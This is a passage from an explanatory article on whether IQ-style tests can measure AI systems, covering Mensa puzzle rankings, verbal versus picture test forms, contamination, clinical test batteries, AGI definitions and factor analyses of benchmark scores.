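| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 | −72 |

Half of the systems have scores that differ by more than 25 points between the two forms. Claude Opus 4.6 would rank above 98 percent of people by one score and below 88 percent by the other. At 3 points per puzzle, those scores correspond to 28 and 12 right answers.

GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 73 is hard to believe. It corresponds to 9 right answers, which about 12 percent of random guessers would match or beat in a single attempt, yet the same system solved nearly all the puzzles when they were presented as pictures. Press accounts also disagree about which system scored 73. Ekonomim and Money.bg both rank GPT-5.4 Pro last with that score, but Money.bg later attributes the 73 to GPT-5.5 Pro and says it scored 130 on the offline puzzles.

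The system that scored 73, whichever it was, did well on the same puzzles in another form or on similar puzzles, so a fault in giving the test or recording the answers explains the score better than a lack of ability does. This entry has a large effect on any comparison of the two forms. Leaving out GPT-5.4 Pro raises the rank correlation between the two columns from 0.12, for all eight systems, to 0.68.

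Even without that entry, the gaps make it hard to treat the score as a measure of one underlying ability. If a system has a certain level of reasoning, that level doesn't change when someone swaps a description for a picture. So at least one of the scores must also depend on something else, most obviously how well the system reads images, which is the kind of irrelevant ability that Meredith blamed for biased items.

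Lott wrote his descriptions with the idea that poor eyesight doesn't make a person less intelligent, which could be a reason to treat the higher score as the true one. Using descriptions is a reasonable way to study how a chatbot reasons, but it makes converting the score to an IQ harder to justify, because Mensa Norway's scale applies to people who looked at pictures and the verbal version has no norm group. The picture version is closer to the conditions under which people take the test, and on that version Claude Opus 4.6 scored too low to appear on Mensa Norway's scale.

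The gap between scores with words and scores with pictures may be temporary. OpenAI's o1 Pro scored 122 with words and 86 with pictures in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 147 with words and, as Analytics Vidhya reports, 135 with pictures. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline puzzles in both forms. If other companies' systems also close the gap, the choice between words and pictures will matter less for these puzzles.

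### What a description gives away

Anyone who describes a puzzle has to decide what is in it. For example, a cell containing a square with a line from corner to corner could be described as "a square with a diagonal line" or "two triangles that share a side". If the rule is that the line turns from one cell to the next, someone who gives the first description has already picked out the part that matters.

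When a verbal version calls a shape "the small triangle" in every cell, the name also shows the chatbot which figures to pair, as the descriptions did for the program FAIRAVEN. People who see the pictures have to work this out themselves.

Words can also make a puzzle harder. Someone looking at a picture may see at once that a pattern is symmetrical, while someone reading a description has to work this out from a list of positions. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to give the descriptions to people and compare their scores with those of people who see the pictures. This would cost little and would also supply the missing norms for the verbal version.

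All the systems that take the verbal version get the same descriptions, so comparing their scores is fairly safe. It is not safe to compare one system's verbal score with another's picture score, although the April 2026 ranking puts both in a single list.

### Answers in the training data

The Mensa Norway puzzles are public, so a system may have met them, or discussions of their answers, during training. Researchers call this contamination. Lott's offline puzzles offer a way to look for it, because a system that relies on remembered answers should do worse on puzzles it has never met. CryptoSlate gives both scores for several systems in April 2025:

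| System | Mensa Norway test | Offline puzzles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro (words) | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| o1 Pro (pictures) | 86 | 97 | −11 |

A gap like o3's could come from contamination or from an offline set that is harder than the public one. According to TechRadar's *AI took a huge leap in IQ*, the offline set's makers designed it to be as hard as the Mensa test, but CryptoSlate calls it harder. Psychologists would settle this by giving both sets to the same people, as Winter and colleagues did with old and new Wechsler tests. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much of o3's 20-point gap came from memory.

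GPT-4o lost 31 points on the offline test, while o1 Pro gained 11 when it took both tests as pictures. If the offline puzzles were simply harder, every system should have lost about the same number of points. Contamination may explain part of the difference, since systems have different training data, but it can't explain why o1 Pro did better on the unseen puzzles. Luck or differences in the drawings must also play a part.

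Keeping puzzles offline doesn't protect them completely. To test a chatbot that runs on a company's computers, TrackingAI has to send it the puzzles. The company then has a copy of the questions, but not the answer key, and could train on them if its rules allow. The risk grows with every round of testing, so an offline set needs new puzzles from time to time.

### Changing the puzzles

Another way to detect memorised answers is to alter a known puzzle so that a different option becomes correct. A system that remembers the old answer will give it again, while one that works out the rule will choose the new one.

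Researchers argued over this kind of test after Webb, Holyoak and Lu published the 2023 study in which GPT-3 outperformed college students on analogies. Lewis and Mitchell found that shuffling the alphabet lowered the GPT models' scores much more than people's, and that one of the two changes they made to digit matrices had a similar effect. Webb and colleagues replied that GPT-4 could solve letter-string problems in unfamiliar alphabets if it could write and run code.

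The disagreement was about what a failure on an altered problem means. Lewis and Mitchell thought it showed that the models' skill depended on familiar material. But an unfamiliar alphabet also forces the solver to count places in a new order, so a model might understand the rule and still lose count, as a person might without pencil and paper. Altered problems are therefore good evidence only if the alteration changes just how familiar the problem is.

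The models in that dispute are several generations old, and newer systems do well on problems that they can't have memorised. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, a system must work out the rules and goal of a small game without instructions. People solve essentially all of these games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent in September 2026 on a set of games that ARC Prize does not publish. Such a system can do more than repeat answers from its training data.

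The same benchmark also shows how much a score can depend on how the test is given. Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when it could retain its own reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* stresses that the model itself had not changed. ARC Prize uses the first set-up to compare systems from different companies, because it gives them all the same conditions. TrackingAI's ranking has no such rule about which form of the test counts.

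### Unlimited practice

A system can still practise for a test made of new puzzles, even though it can't remember the answers. People can practise too. Mensa lets visitors take a similar 35-puzzle challenge as often as they like, and says the same person often gets different scores on different days. But Besold and colleagues note that training raises people's scores only so far, and few people would spend months on matrix puzzles.

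A company could generate millions of such puzzles by computer and train a system on them. The system's score on Lott's offline set would rise even if it had not been trained on those particular puzzles. The Perl program of 2003 had the same advantage. TrackingAI's researchers acknowledge the possibility of such training, according to CryptoSlate, which adds that companies reveal little about their training data.

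If heavy training on matrices accounts for the whole rise in offline scores from 116 to 136 between April 2025 and July 2026, the newer systems would still be better at matrices, but the rise would not suggest that they had improved at anything else. A person's IQ score likewise means less after months of coaching. To find out whether the systems had improved more broadly, researchers would have to test the same systems on kinds of problems that nobody had trained them for.

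### The case for the ranking

Lott says he ranks chatbots because he finds it fascinating, because it helps him decide which systems would be most productive to try, and because it helps him think about what AI can do and about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. None of these reasons requires a chatbot to have an IQ in the sense that a person does.

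The ranking is most useful for choosing which systems to try when the systems took the same form of the test and their scores are too far apart for luck to explain the difference. The picture scores of GPT-5.4 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, 145 and 79, meet both conditions, so it is safe to conclude that GPT-5.4 Pro was much better at these puzzles. The scores don't establish whether it was also better at other work. ETtoday reports GPT-5.6's offline score alongside stories from developers, one of whom built a customer service system from a single sentence of instructions. These stories show that the system can do useful work, but they are a selection of successes. A developer who wants to know which system writes the best code can give several of them the same programming task.

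Lott's third reason has better support, because the offline scores allow a comparison over time. The best score rose by 20 points in fifteen months, on puzzles that TrackingAI had kept private. If TrackingAI kept the puzzles and the procedure the same, this is fairly good evidence that AI systems got better at solving new matrix puzzles. The number of puzzles solved, which Lott printed beside the IQs in his first ranking, would show the same progress without comparing AI systems to people.

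## Can a clinical test battery profile an AI system?

Unlike the Mensa Norway test, a clinical battery such as the Wechsler scales gives a score for each subtest. Psychologists read these scores as a profile of a person's strengths and weaknesses. A large gap between two scores can be a sign of dyslexia or another specific disorder.

Researchers have used clinical test batteries to profile AI systems. Each subscore in a profile is a rank among people, as an IQ is, although a profile seems like a more modest measure that only separates what a system does well from what it does badly. Psychologists can interpret a gap between subscores only because they know what usually causes such gaps in people.

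### A database takes a test for young children

In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015), Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues gave ConceptNet 4 the verbal part of a Wechsler test for children aged four to seven. ConceptNet 4 is a database of common-sense statements collected from web users. Each statement links two concepts by one of about twenty relations, as in "a fawn is a deer".

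The researchers wrote fewer than 500 lines of code to turn questions into database searches. For "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?", the program removed "why", reduced the rest to the concepts "put sunscreen" and "summer", and looked for what the database associated most strongly with them. It kept only relations that suit a why-question, such as "causes" and "used for". Its best match was that sunscreen is used for "box". It did better on "Why do we shower?", answering "become clean". The researchers made up both questions for practice because the publisher keeps the real ones secret. A psychologist on the team scored the program's answers to the real test questions.

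| Subtest | Similar question | Scaled score at age 4 (average 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both …? | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
| Word Reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

The standard verbal IQ combines Information, Word Reasoning and Vocabulary. ConceptNet's verbal IQ was 100 by the norms for four-year-olds, 88 by those for five-year-olds and 72 by those for seven-year-olds. The answers were the same each time, and since ConceptNet has no age comparable to a child's, nobody can say which IQ is right.

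The examiner may also choose other subtests. ConceptNet's three best subtests put it at the 79th percentile of four-year-olds, and its three worst put it at the 21st. On a bell curve, those percentiles correspond to IQs of about 112 and 88.

### Why "as clever as a four-year-old" does not follow

ConceptNet's score corresponds to a mental age of about four, and the researchers titled their preliminary 2013 report "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System". By 2015 they were warning that the result does not show that ConceptNet has the verbal abilities of a four-year-old, citing ordinary common sense and the wide spread between its subtest scores.

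Some of the program's wrong answers were unlike those a child would give. In one practice item, it received three clues: an animal that has a mane if it is male, an animal that lives in Africa, and a big yellowish-brown cat. Its five best answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. A child might say "tiger", but would hardly say "farm" after hearing that the thing is an animal. Asked what a saw is used for, the program answered that an eye is used to see, because its language tools treated "saw" as a form of "see". It also said that swallowed food goes to the refrigerator.

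A four-year-old usually gets a question wrong because she hasn't learned the answer yet. ConceptNet often had the relevant facts but lost the question's meaning while searching for them. A child and an AI system with the same total score can therefore need quite different remedies.

After an update, the database contained about 5 percent more concepts, yet its Similarities score fell from 19 to 13, or from three standard deviations above the four-year-old average to one. A psychologist would be alarmed by such a drop in a child. But the new version scored 19 again when the researchers accepted any of the program's five best answers, so the program still found the right answers but no longer ranked them first.

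A mental age also implies future development. A child with an average score at four will probably have an average score at seven, because she will have learned three more years' worth of words and facts. ConceptNet would still have answered like a four-year-old three years later unless somebody had added to it.

Ohlsson and colleagues learned more from the subscores. The program was weakest on Comprehension, which consists mostly of why-questions. Researchers who build question-answering systems already knew from other work that why-questions are hard.

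### Ten language models on the adult test

Nine years later, common-sense questions were no longer a weak point. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave subtests of the WAIS-IV, the edition before the WAIS-5, to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nine of the ten scored at least 17 out of 19 on the adult version of Comprehension.

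The researchers turned the items and the manual's instructions into written prompts. Two clinical psychologists scored the answers using the norms for people aged 25 to 29. Only the six models that could process images took the picture subtests. No model took Block Design, in which the person copies a pattern with real blocks. The researchers also left out the processing-speed subtests because they saw no way to give them under conditions that fit the norms. The full-scale IQ requires those subtests, so the researchers did not calculate one.

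| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 |
| Gemini Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini Nano | 89 | 95 | – |

Claude 3 Opus scored 88 points higher on the verbal part than on the perceptual part. About 0.2 percent of the norm group had a comparable gap, and in a person it would be a reason to check for a brain injury or very poor eyesight. All six models that took the picture subtests had a gap of at least 64 points. These models came from three companies, which suggests a common cause in how the models of 2024 processed images.

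Those models are now outdated, and part of the pattern no longer holds. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro was doing well on the Mensa Norway matrices even when they were presented as images. But the models that Tan and colleagues compared with children in 2026 were still close to chance on mental rotation. Matrix and rotation scores correlate well enough in people for one perceptual score to cover both, but in models, progress on one has not brought progress on the other. There was an early sign of this in the Wechsler results. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on matrices rose from 1 to 8 and the score on pictured scales from 1 to 10, while the score for spotting what is missing from a picture stayed at 1.

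Even the verbal score could be misleading, because it could average very different results. Gemini Nano, a small model designed to run on devices, got 89, which is slightly below average for a person. But it scored 19 on general knowledge, the highest possible score, compared with 4 on vocabulary and 1 on saying what two words have in common.

### What each subtest measures in a person and in a model

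In the digit span test, a person hears a sequence of digits once and repeats it. Among people aged 25 to 29, 17.5 percent can repeat nine digits, the longest sequence in the test. All ten models repeated nine, including Gemini Nano. But the digits stay in a language model's context window, the text it can use at one time, while it writes its answer, so repeating them is closer to copying from a page than to remembering. The score also can't distinguish between the models, since they all got the maximum. Tasks that required rearranging the list were more informative, because Gemini Nano could repeat only three digits backwards and failed every item that mixed letters with numbers.

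The arithmetic subtest has a similar problem. People must work out the answers in their heads, without pen and paper, but a model that writes out its working before answering is in effect using pen and paper.

The size of a person's vocabulary partly indicates how well they learn, because people pick up most words from meeting them a few times in conversation or in books. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, likely including dictionaries and many uses of every word in the test. A high vocabulary score is therefore good evidence that a model can define words, but poor evidence that it could learn a new word from two examples, which is roughly what a psychologist would infer about a person with that score.

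Speed scores are even harder to interpret. People who match symbols quickly also tend to do somewhat better on other tests. But a model's speed depends on the company's chips, how many other customers are using them and how much reasoning the model writes before answering. Moving the same model to faster chips would raise its speed score without raising its other scores.

Block Design requires vision, spatial reasoning and hands. An examiner could let a model describe the arrangement of the blocks in words, but then the norms would no longer apply. When a model takes a picture subtest, software first converts the image into numbers, a step called image encoding. If this step loses detail the puzzle depends on, the model cannot recover it by reasoning. As with the Mensa puzzles, a low score may therefore reflect poor vision rather than poor reasoning.

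The wording of the instructions can also affect scores. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues left in phrases such as "Listen" and "Just say what I say". Some models replied that they were text-based and couldn't hear any numbers, and these replies earned no marks although they were true. In other subtests the change to text helped the models, because they could consult the whole question while answering. The researchers list the non-standard administration as a limitation of the study.

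### A dementia test for chatbots

In December 2024 Roy Dayan, a doctor in Jerusalem, and two colleagues published results for chatbots on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test that doctors use to screen patients for dementia. Patients draw a clock showing a given time, count down from 100 in sevens and remember a list of words, among other tasks. A score of 26 out of 30 counts as normal. Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows* reports that the best version of ChatGPT scored 26 and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. Most of the chatbots did well on naming, attention and language, but all did badly on visual and spatial tasks.

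The study appeared in the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, a medical journal that prints light-hearted research in that issue. The abstract, which Language Log's *Age against the machine* (2025) reprints, states that older chatbots, "like older patients", tend to do worse. The journal's publisher, BMJ Group (2024), continued the joke by quoting the prediction that neurologists may soon be treating "virtual patients". Several news outlets then reported the decline without the joke. As a commenter at Language Log pointed out, an "older" chatbot is one that a company released earlier, and it was worse from the start.

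Aaron Sterling and Roxana Daneshjou made the same point more formally in a letter to the journal. They wrote that a claim about decline requires testing the same model more than once, but Dayan's team had compared different models at one time. The Flynn effect creates a similar problem in human testing. If seventy-year-olds do worse than thirty-year-olds on a test, part of the gap may come from being born earlier rather than from ageing. For chatbots whose makers leave them unchanged, the whole gap comes from differences between the models rather than from decline.

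Another critic, the Boston researcher Aya Awwad, asked why anyone would test chatbots on visual tasks, given that hospitals would use them to process text. The objection is fair for a chatbot that only summarises articles, but weaker for one that doctors might ask to read a scan or a chart.

The problem with reading clinical signs into a chatbot's answers is clearest in individual examples. When asked where it was, Claude replied that this would depend on where the user was. The study compared this to how patients with dementia turn such a question back on the doctor. A healthy person in a hospital knows they are in one, so a patient who deflects the question is covering up a gap in memory. Claude had no information about its location, so its reply was reasonable. The study also noted that no chatbot expressed concern about a boy about to fall in a picture, and compared this to the loss of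 empathy in one form of dementia. But the chatbots may have only been describing the picture, which people taking a test often think is the task.

Dayan answered that many critics had taken the framing too literally. He and his colleagues had questioned the chatbots as they would question patients to show how differently the two work, and to cast doubt on claims that chatbots could replace doctors. His results and the Wechsler results do support a narrower claim, that the chatbots of 2024 were unreliable at visual tasks. Some later researchers have cited his scores without the humour. *DiAbot*, which describes a conversational system for dementia screening, lists them among the limits of language models.

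### Defining general AI by human abilities

The most ambitious profile does not use norm groups. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern clinical batteries. Psychologists built the theory from a century of data showing which test scores rise and fall together among people. It sorts mental abilities into broad ones, such as reasoning, and narrow ones within them, such as finding a rule from examples.

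The definition has ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each. A system earns points for the tasks it can do, regardless of what share of people can do them.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
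| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Newer models may have closed some of GPT-5's gaps. For example, GPT-5 got no credit for working out an unstated rule from feedback, but GPT-6 Astra has since solved many unfamiliar games that require something similar.

The zero for memory storage is the most striking entry. The tasks include recalling the plot of a film from last weekend and applying a correction the user made in an earlier conversation. Companies work around the gap with very long context windows, which let a system reread earlier material instead of remembering it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and fail on tasks that take days or weeks.

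How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to know whether AI has the same abilities as people should give no credit for rereading. An employer may not mind rereading if the work gets done, just as they wouldn't mind an employee keeping a notebook. The claim that workarounds fail on long tasks can be tested, and the result may change as systems improve.

Most criticism has been about the total score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects that it is a flat checklist with equal weights. A system could earn 9 points for speed while remembering nothing from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the total, which is an arithmetic mean. In such a mean, strengths make up for weaknesses, so a system with nine perfect scores and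 one zero gets 90 percent. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give that system 0. It would also give 0 to both GPT-4 and GPT-5, hiding all the progress between them.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They say that the total could be misleading, that other weights would be reasonable and that people should report the whole profile. They also leave the grading to human judgement, so two graders may give the same system different totals.

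*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 assessment of rival AGI definitions, credits the framework's predetermined list of abilities with preventing a company from declaring success on whichever abilities its system happens to have. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether it is enough for a system to perform when someone prompts it.

A deeper worry is that psychologists found the ten abilities on the list by studying how people differ. If all healthy people have some ability to much the same degree, it produces no differences in scores, so this method can't detect it. An AI system might lack such an ability, get full marks on all ten and still be unable to do things that any adult can do. The list is a sensible place to start looking for gaps, but a score of 100 percent would not prove that there are none.

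### Following up a low score

A psychologist who sees one low subscore gives the person other tasks that require the same ability and asks whether the difficulty also occurs at school or at work. The same procedure works for AI systems and doesn't require norms.

Claude 3 Opus scored at the very bottom on naming what is missing from a picture. To find out why, a researcher could describe the same scenes in words. If the model then found the missing part, that would suggest it could reason about the scene but had trouble processing the image. The researcher could also ask simple questions about the pictures, such as how many people are in them. Wrong answers would suggest a general problem with image encoding, while right answers would suggest a more specific one, such as difficulty detecting that something is absent. A manufacturer that wanted to use the model to check photographs of finished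 products could remove a screw from some of the products and count how often the model reported it missing.

The score of zero for memory storage is even easier to check. A user can tell an assistant on Monday to write all dates in a certain format, then start a new conversation on Tuesday and see whether it does. If so, the user still has to check whether it remembers a long story as well as a short instruction, since a company may have built a feature that saves only short instructions.

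High scores also need to be checked against the task the model will do. A lawyer who wants a model to keep track of forty witnesses across a long case file learns almost nothing from its perfect digit span score. She would do better to ask it who said what in a closed case and compare its answers with the file.

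## Is there a general factor among AI systems?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so one IQ score can stand for many abilities. A single score for AI systems is useful only if their abilities are related in the same way, and researchers can find that out only by comparing AI systems with each other. If models that did well on one test also did well on everything else, a lawyer could skip her own checks of a model.

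### How much a single number can carry

Researchers study this question with factor analysis. In its simplest form, the method finds the weighted total of the test scores that best captures the differences between test-takers. The more of these differences it captures, the less information one loses by reporting only the total.

Suppose that 12 tests all correlate with each other at 0.6. On a common scale, each test contributes one unit of variance, so there are 12 units in all. The best total weights the tests equally, because they are all alike. It carries one unit for a test's correlation with itself and 0.6 for its correlation with each of the other eleven:

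(1 + 11 × 0.6)/12 = 7.6/12 ≈ 63%

If the 12 tests were unrelated, the share would be 1/12, or 8 percent. With five tests, it would be 20 percent if they were unrelated and 68 percent if they correlated at 0.6. A study with few tests can therefore report a higher percentage than a study with many, even if the correlations are the same.

### Factor analyses of language models

These studies treat each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Burnell, Hao and colleagues believed that *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) was the first such study. Ilić and Gignac used a much larger collection of results for *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), taken from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near-copies from an initial 3,862 models, leaving 591. Two newer analyses are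 *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One factor, 90% |

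The general factor in people usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in test scores, according to Ilić and Gignac, so the one among models looks stronger. They think this is partly because benchmarks are long. Half of their tests had 300 items or more, so chance has little effect on the scores. For the six tests with 52 items or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63 instead of 0.73, still above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical for people.

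Their tests were also less varied than a clinical battery. None required spatial reasoning or memory for new material, and three tests of general and professional knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost the same test. Adding near-duplicates strengthens the general factor even when the models haven't changed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its own strong factor partly as a sign of this problem, because many current benchmarks seem to measure the same thing.

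Burnell and colleagues instead found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and predicting the next word of a text. This conflicts with the other studies less than it seems. Scores on their 27 tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, so the best single weighted total of the scores would have captured at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58 percent, of the variance. They kept three factors because a standard method for choosing the number gave three, and the correlations between those factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. They also warn that their statistical model fitted the data rather poorly, as one would expect with barely more AI models than tasks.

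The three factors do show differences that a single total would average out. Models that developers had trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). For instance, the open model BLOOM was about average at reasoning and among the best at predicting text.

A general factor doesn't show that the models are intelligent, either. Ilić and Gignac call theirs "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a system has already learned to do. Correlations can't settle this, just as a student who does well in every exam may learn unusually fast or may have studied every subject for longer. Telling the two apart requires problems that neither kind of student has prepared for, and Ilić and Gignac say none of their 12 tests was a good measure of solving new problems.

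### Do size and compute explain the correlations?

The tests may correlate only because some models were trained with more compute, meaning more calculation. More compute tends to improve a model at almost everything, so two unrelated skills could improve together.

Suppose that two skills correlate at 0.81 with each other and that each correlates at 0.9 with compute. Their partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains among models with equal compute, is

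(0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9)/√((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.9²)) = 0

Among models with the same compute, being good at one skill would then say nothing about the other.

Researchers rarely know how much compute a model had, so they use substitutes such as its size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model). The number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with Ilić and Gignac's general factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied 19 language and reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for model size.

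Krakauer controlled for release date instead, since newer models are usually better at everything. He estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below the trend. The first factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. So neither size nor date accounts for all of the correlation.

These results don't rule out compute, because both substitutes are rough. A model's compute depends on how much text it learned from as well as on its size. Return to the two skills whose correlation is entirely due to compute, and suppose that size correlates with compute at 0.6. Size then correlates with each skill at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, the same figure that Ilić and Gignac found for their general factor. A researcher who controls for size gets

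(0.81 − 0.54²)/(1 − 0.54²) ≈ 0.73

The correlation has hardly changed, even though compute explains all of it. Release date has a similar weakness. Two models from the same month can differ greatly in compute, because companies release small, cheap models alongside large ones.

Shared training data is another possible cause. A company that gathers more or cleaner text may improve its model's scores in history, law and medicine at once. Krakauer names this possibility but doesn't test it. A good test would be to train several models of the same size on different mixtures of text and see which scores still rise together.

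Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for size. In the standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks shared. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size, it split into two factors that accounted for 41 and 36 percent. But that analysis also rescales the scores so that a step from 98 to 99 percent counts for more than a step from 50 to 51. When Kearns rescaled the scores and left size out, the split was almost the same, at 41 and 37 percent. The rescaling, not size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, which means that finding one big factor can depend on how a researcher scales the scores.

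If compute turns out to be the cause, the general factor would still be useful for prediction as long as companies keep using extra compute to improve their models on all kinds of tasks. It would be poor at predicting the abilities of a model whose makers had focused mostly on one skill, such as programming.

### How the choice of models changes the factor

A factor reflects only differences between test-takers. All ten models that took the Wechsler subtests got the top score for repeating digits, so that task would have no weight in a general factor among them, although it helps to measure the general factor in people. Models also differ in ways that people don't, such as whether a company has trained them to follow instructions. Even if a factor explained the same share of variance in models and in people, it could represent a different ability in each.

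The mix of models matters as well. Suppose that old models average 40 percent on both a mathematics test and a law test, and new models average 80 percent on both. Within each generation, scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the two tests are unrelated. A researcher who tests equal numbers of old and new models finds a correlation of

20²/(20² + 10²) = 0.8

because each generation's average lies 20 points from the overall mean. A researcher who tests only the new models finds no correlation at all. Both would be right about their own sample.

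In Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks, the first factor accounted for 92 percent of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 percent among seven released between April and September 2024. He thinks companies had begun to specialise, for example by training models for code or for long chains of reasoning.

The evidence for a decline is weak. With seven models in each period, one unusual model can change the result a lot, and Krakauer's significance tests show only that there was a first factor in both periods, not that it became weaker. The first period was also twice as long, and scores on competition mathematics were rising by about 34 points a year, so the first group probably contained a wider mix of weak and strong models, which raises correlations. Krakauer accepts that the four models from after September 2024 are too few to draw a firm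 conclusion.

He also infers that models trade one skill for another. After he removed the general factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the method almost guarantees a negative average. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, removing the factor leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. This alone produces an average correlation of about −1/4. The correlations between particular benchmarks are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still had a correlation of 0.59, which the arithmetic doesn't require.

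He also found that the factor "rotated" by 6.4 degrees when the model DeepSeek V3 entered the sample, meaning that the weights of the five benchmarks changed. The cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.99, so the old and new weights were almost identical. Adding a sixth benchmark changed the weights more, and the weight of a programming test fell from 0.45 to 0.20, but only nine models had taken all six.

### An index without a human scale

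The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is mainly meant to compare models over long periods, even after older benchmarks have become too easy and newer models are no longer tested on them. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index links 41 benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them.

The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the model that psychologists use for single test items, but applies it to whole benchmarks. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

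1/(1 + e^(a(D − C)))

where a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Suppose that a is 1 for two benchmarks. Model A gets 90 percent on the easy one and 30 percent on the hard one. Model B has taken only the hard one and gets 50 percent, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, while A's is 0.85 units lower. A is 2.2 units above the easy benchmark, which puts B about 3.05 units above it. B should therefore score about 95 percent on a benchmark that it has never taken.

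The scale's units are arbitrary, so two points must be fixed to define them, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale is not based on human scores, so 130 does not mean two standard deviations above the human average, as it usually does on an IQ test.

The prediction for model B is reliable only if one capability explains most of the differences between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* provides evidence that one does. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so models that are good at mathematics, for example, also tend to be good at programming. This is a reasonable basis for an overall ranking, but exceptions are common. If scores follow bell curves, a rank correlation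 of 0.73 means that in nearly a quarter of pairs of models, the model that does better on one benchmark does worse on the other.

Epoch AI reduces this problem by requiring results on at least four benchmarks before giving a model a general score, and by providing separate indices for areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity. The data are still uneven. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that smaller models have patchier coverage, and its *Included benchmarks* lists some benchmarks whose scores come from the models' developers.

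*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the index by adding human results to the same scale, but calls a single axis for people and AI systems "arguably quite objectionable". Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. The extension therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one.

### AI IQ

In May 2026 Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor, launched AI IQ, a website that gives an estimated IQ to more than 50 language models and plots them on a bell curve. The models don't take an IQ test. As Digital Today explains, the site converts their results on public benchmarks. VentureBeat describes the calculation:

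1. The site sorts 12 benchmarks into four areas: abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. Abstract reasoning, for example, consists of two sets of coloured-grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.
2. A "hand-calibrated" curve for each benchmark converts the raw score into an IQ.
3. Benchmarks that are easy, or whose answers models may have seen in training, have lower ceilings, which stop them from pushing a score above 100. Harder benchmarks have higher ceilings.
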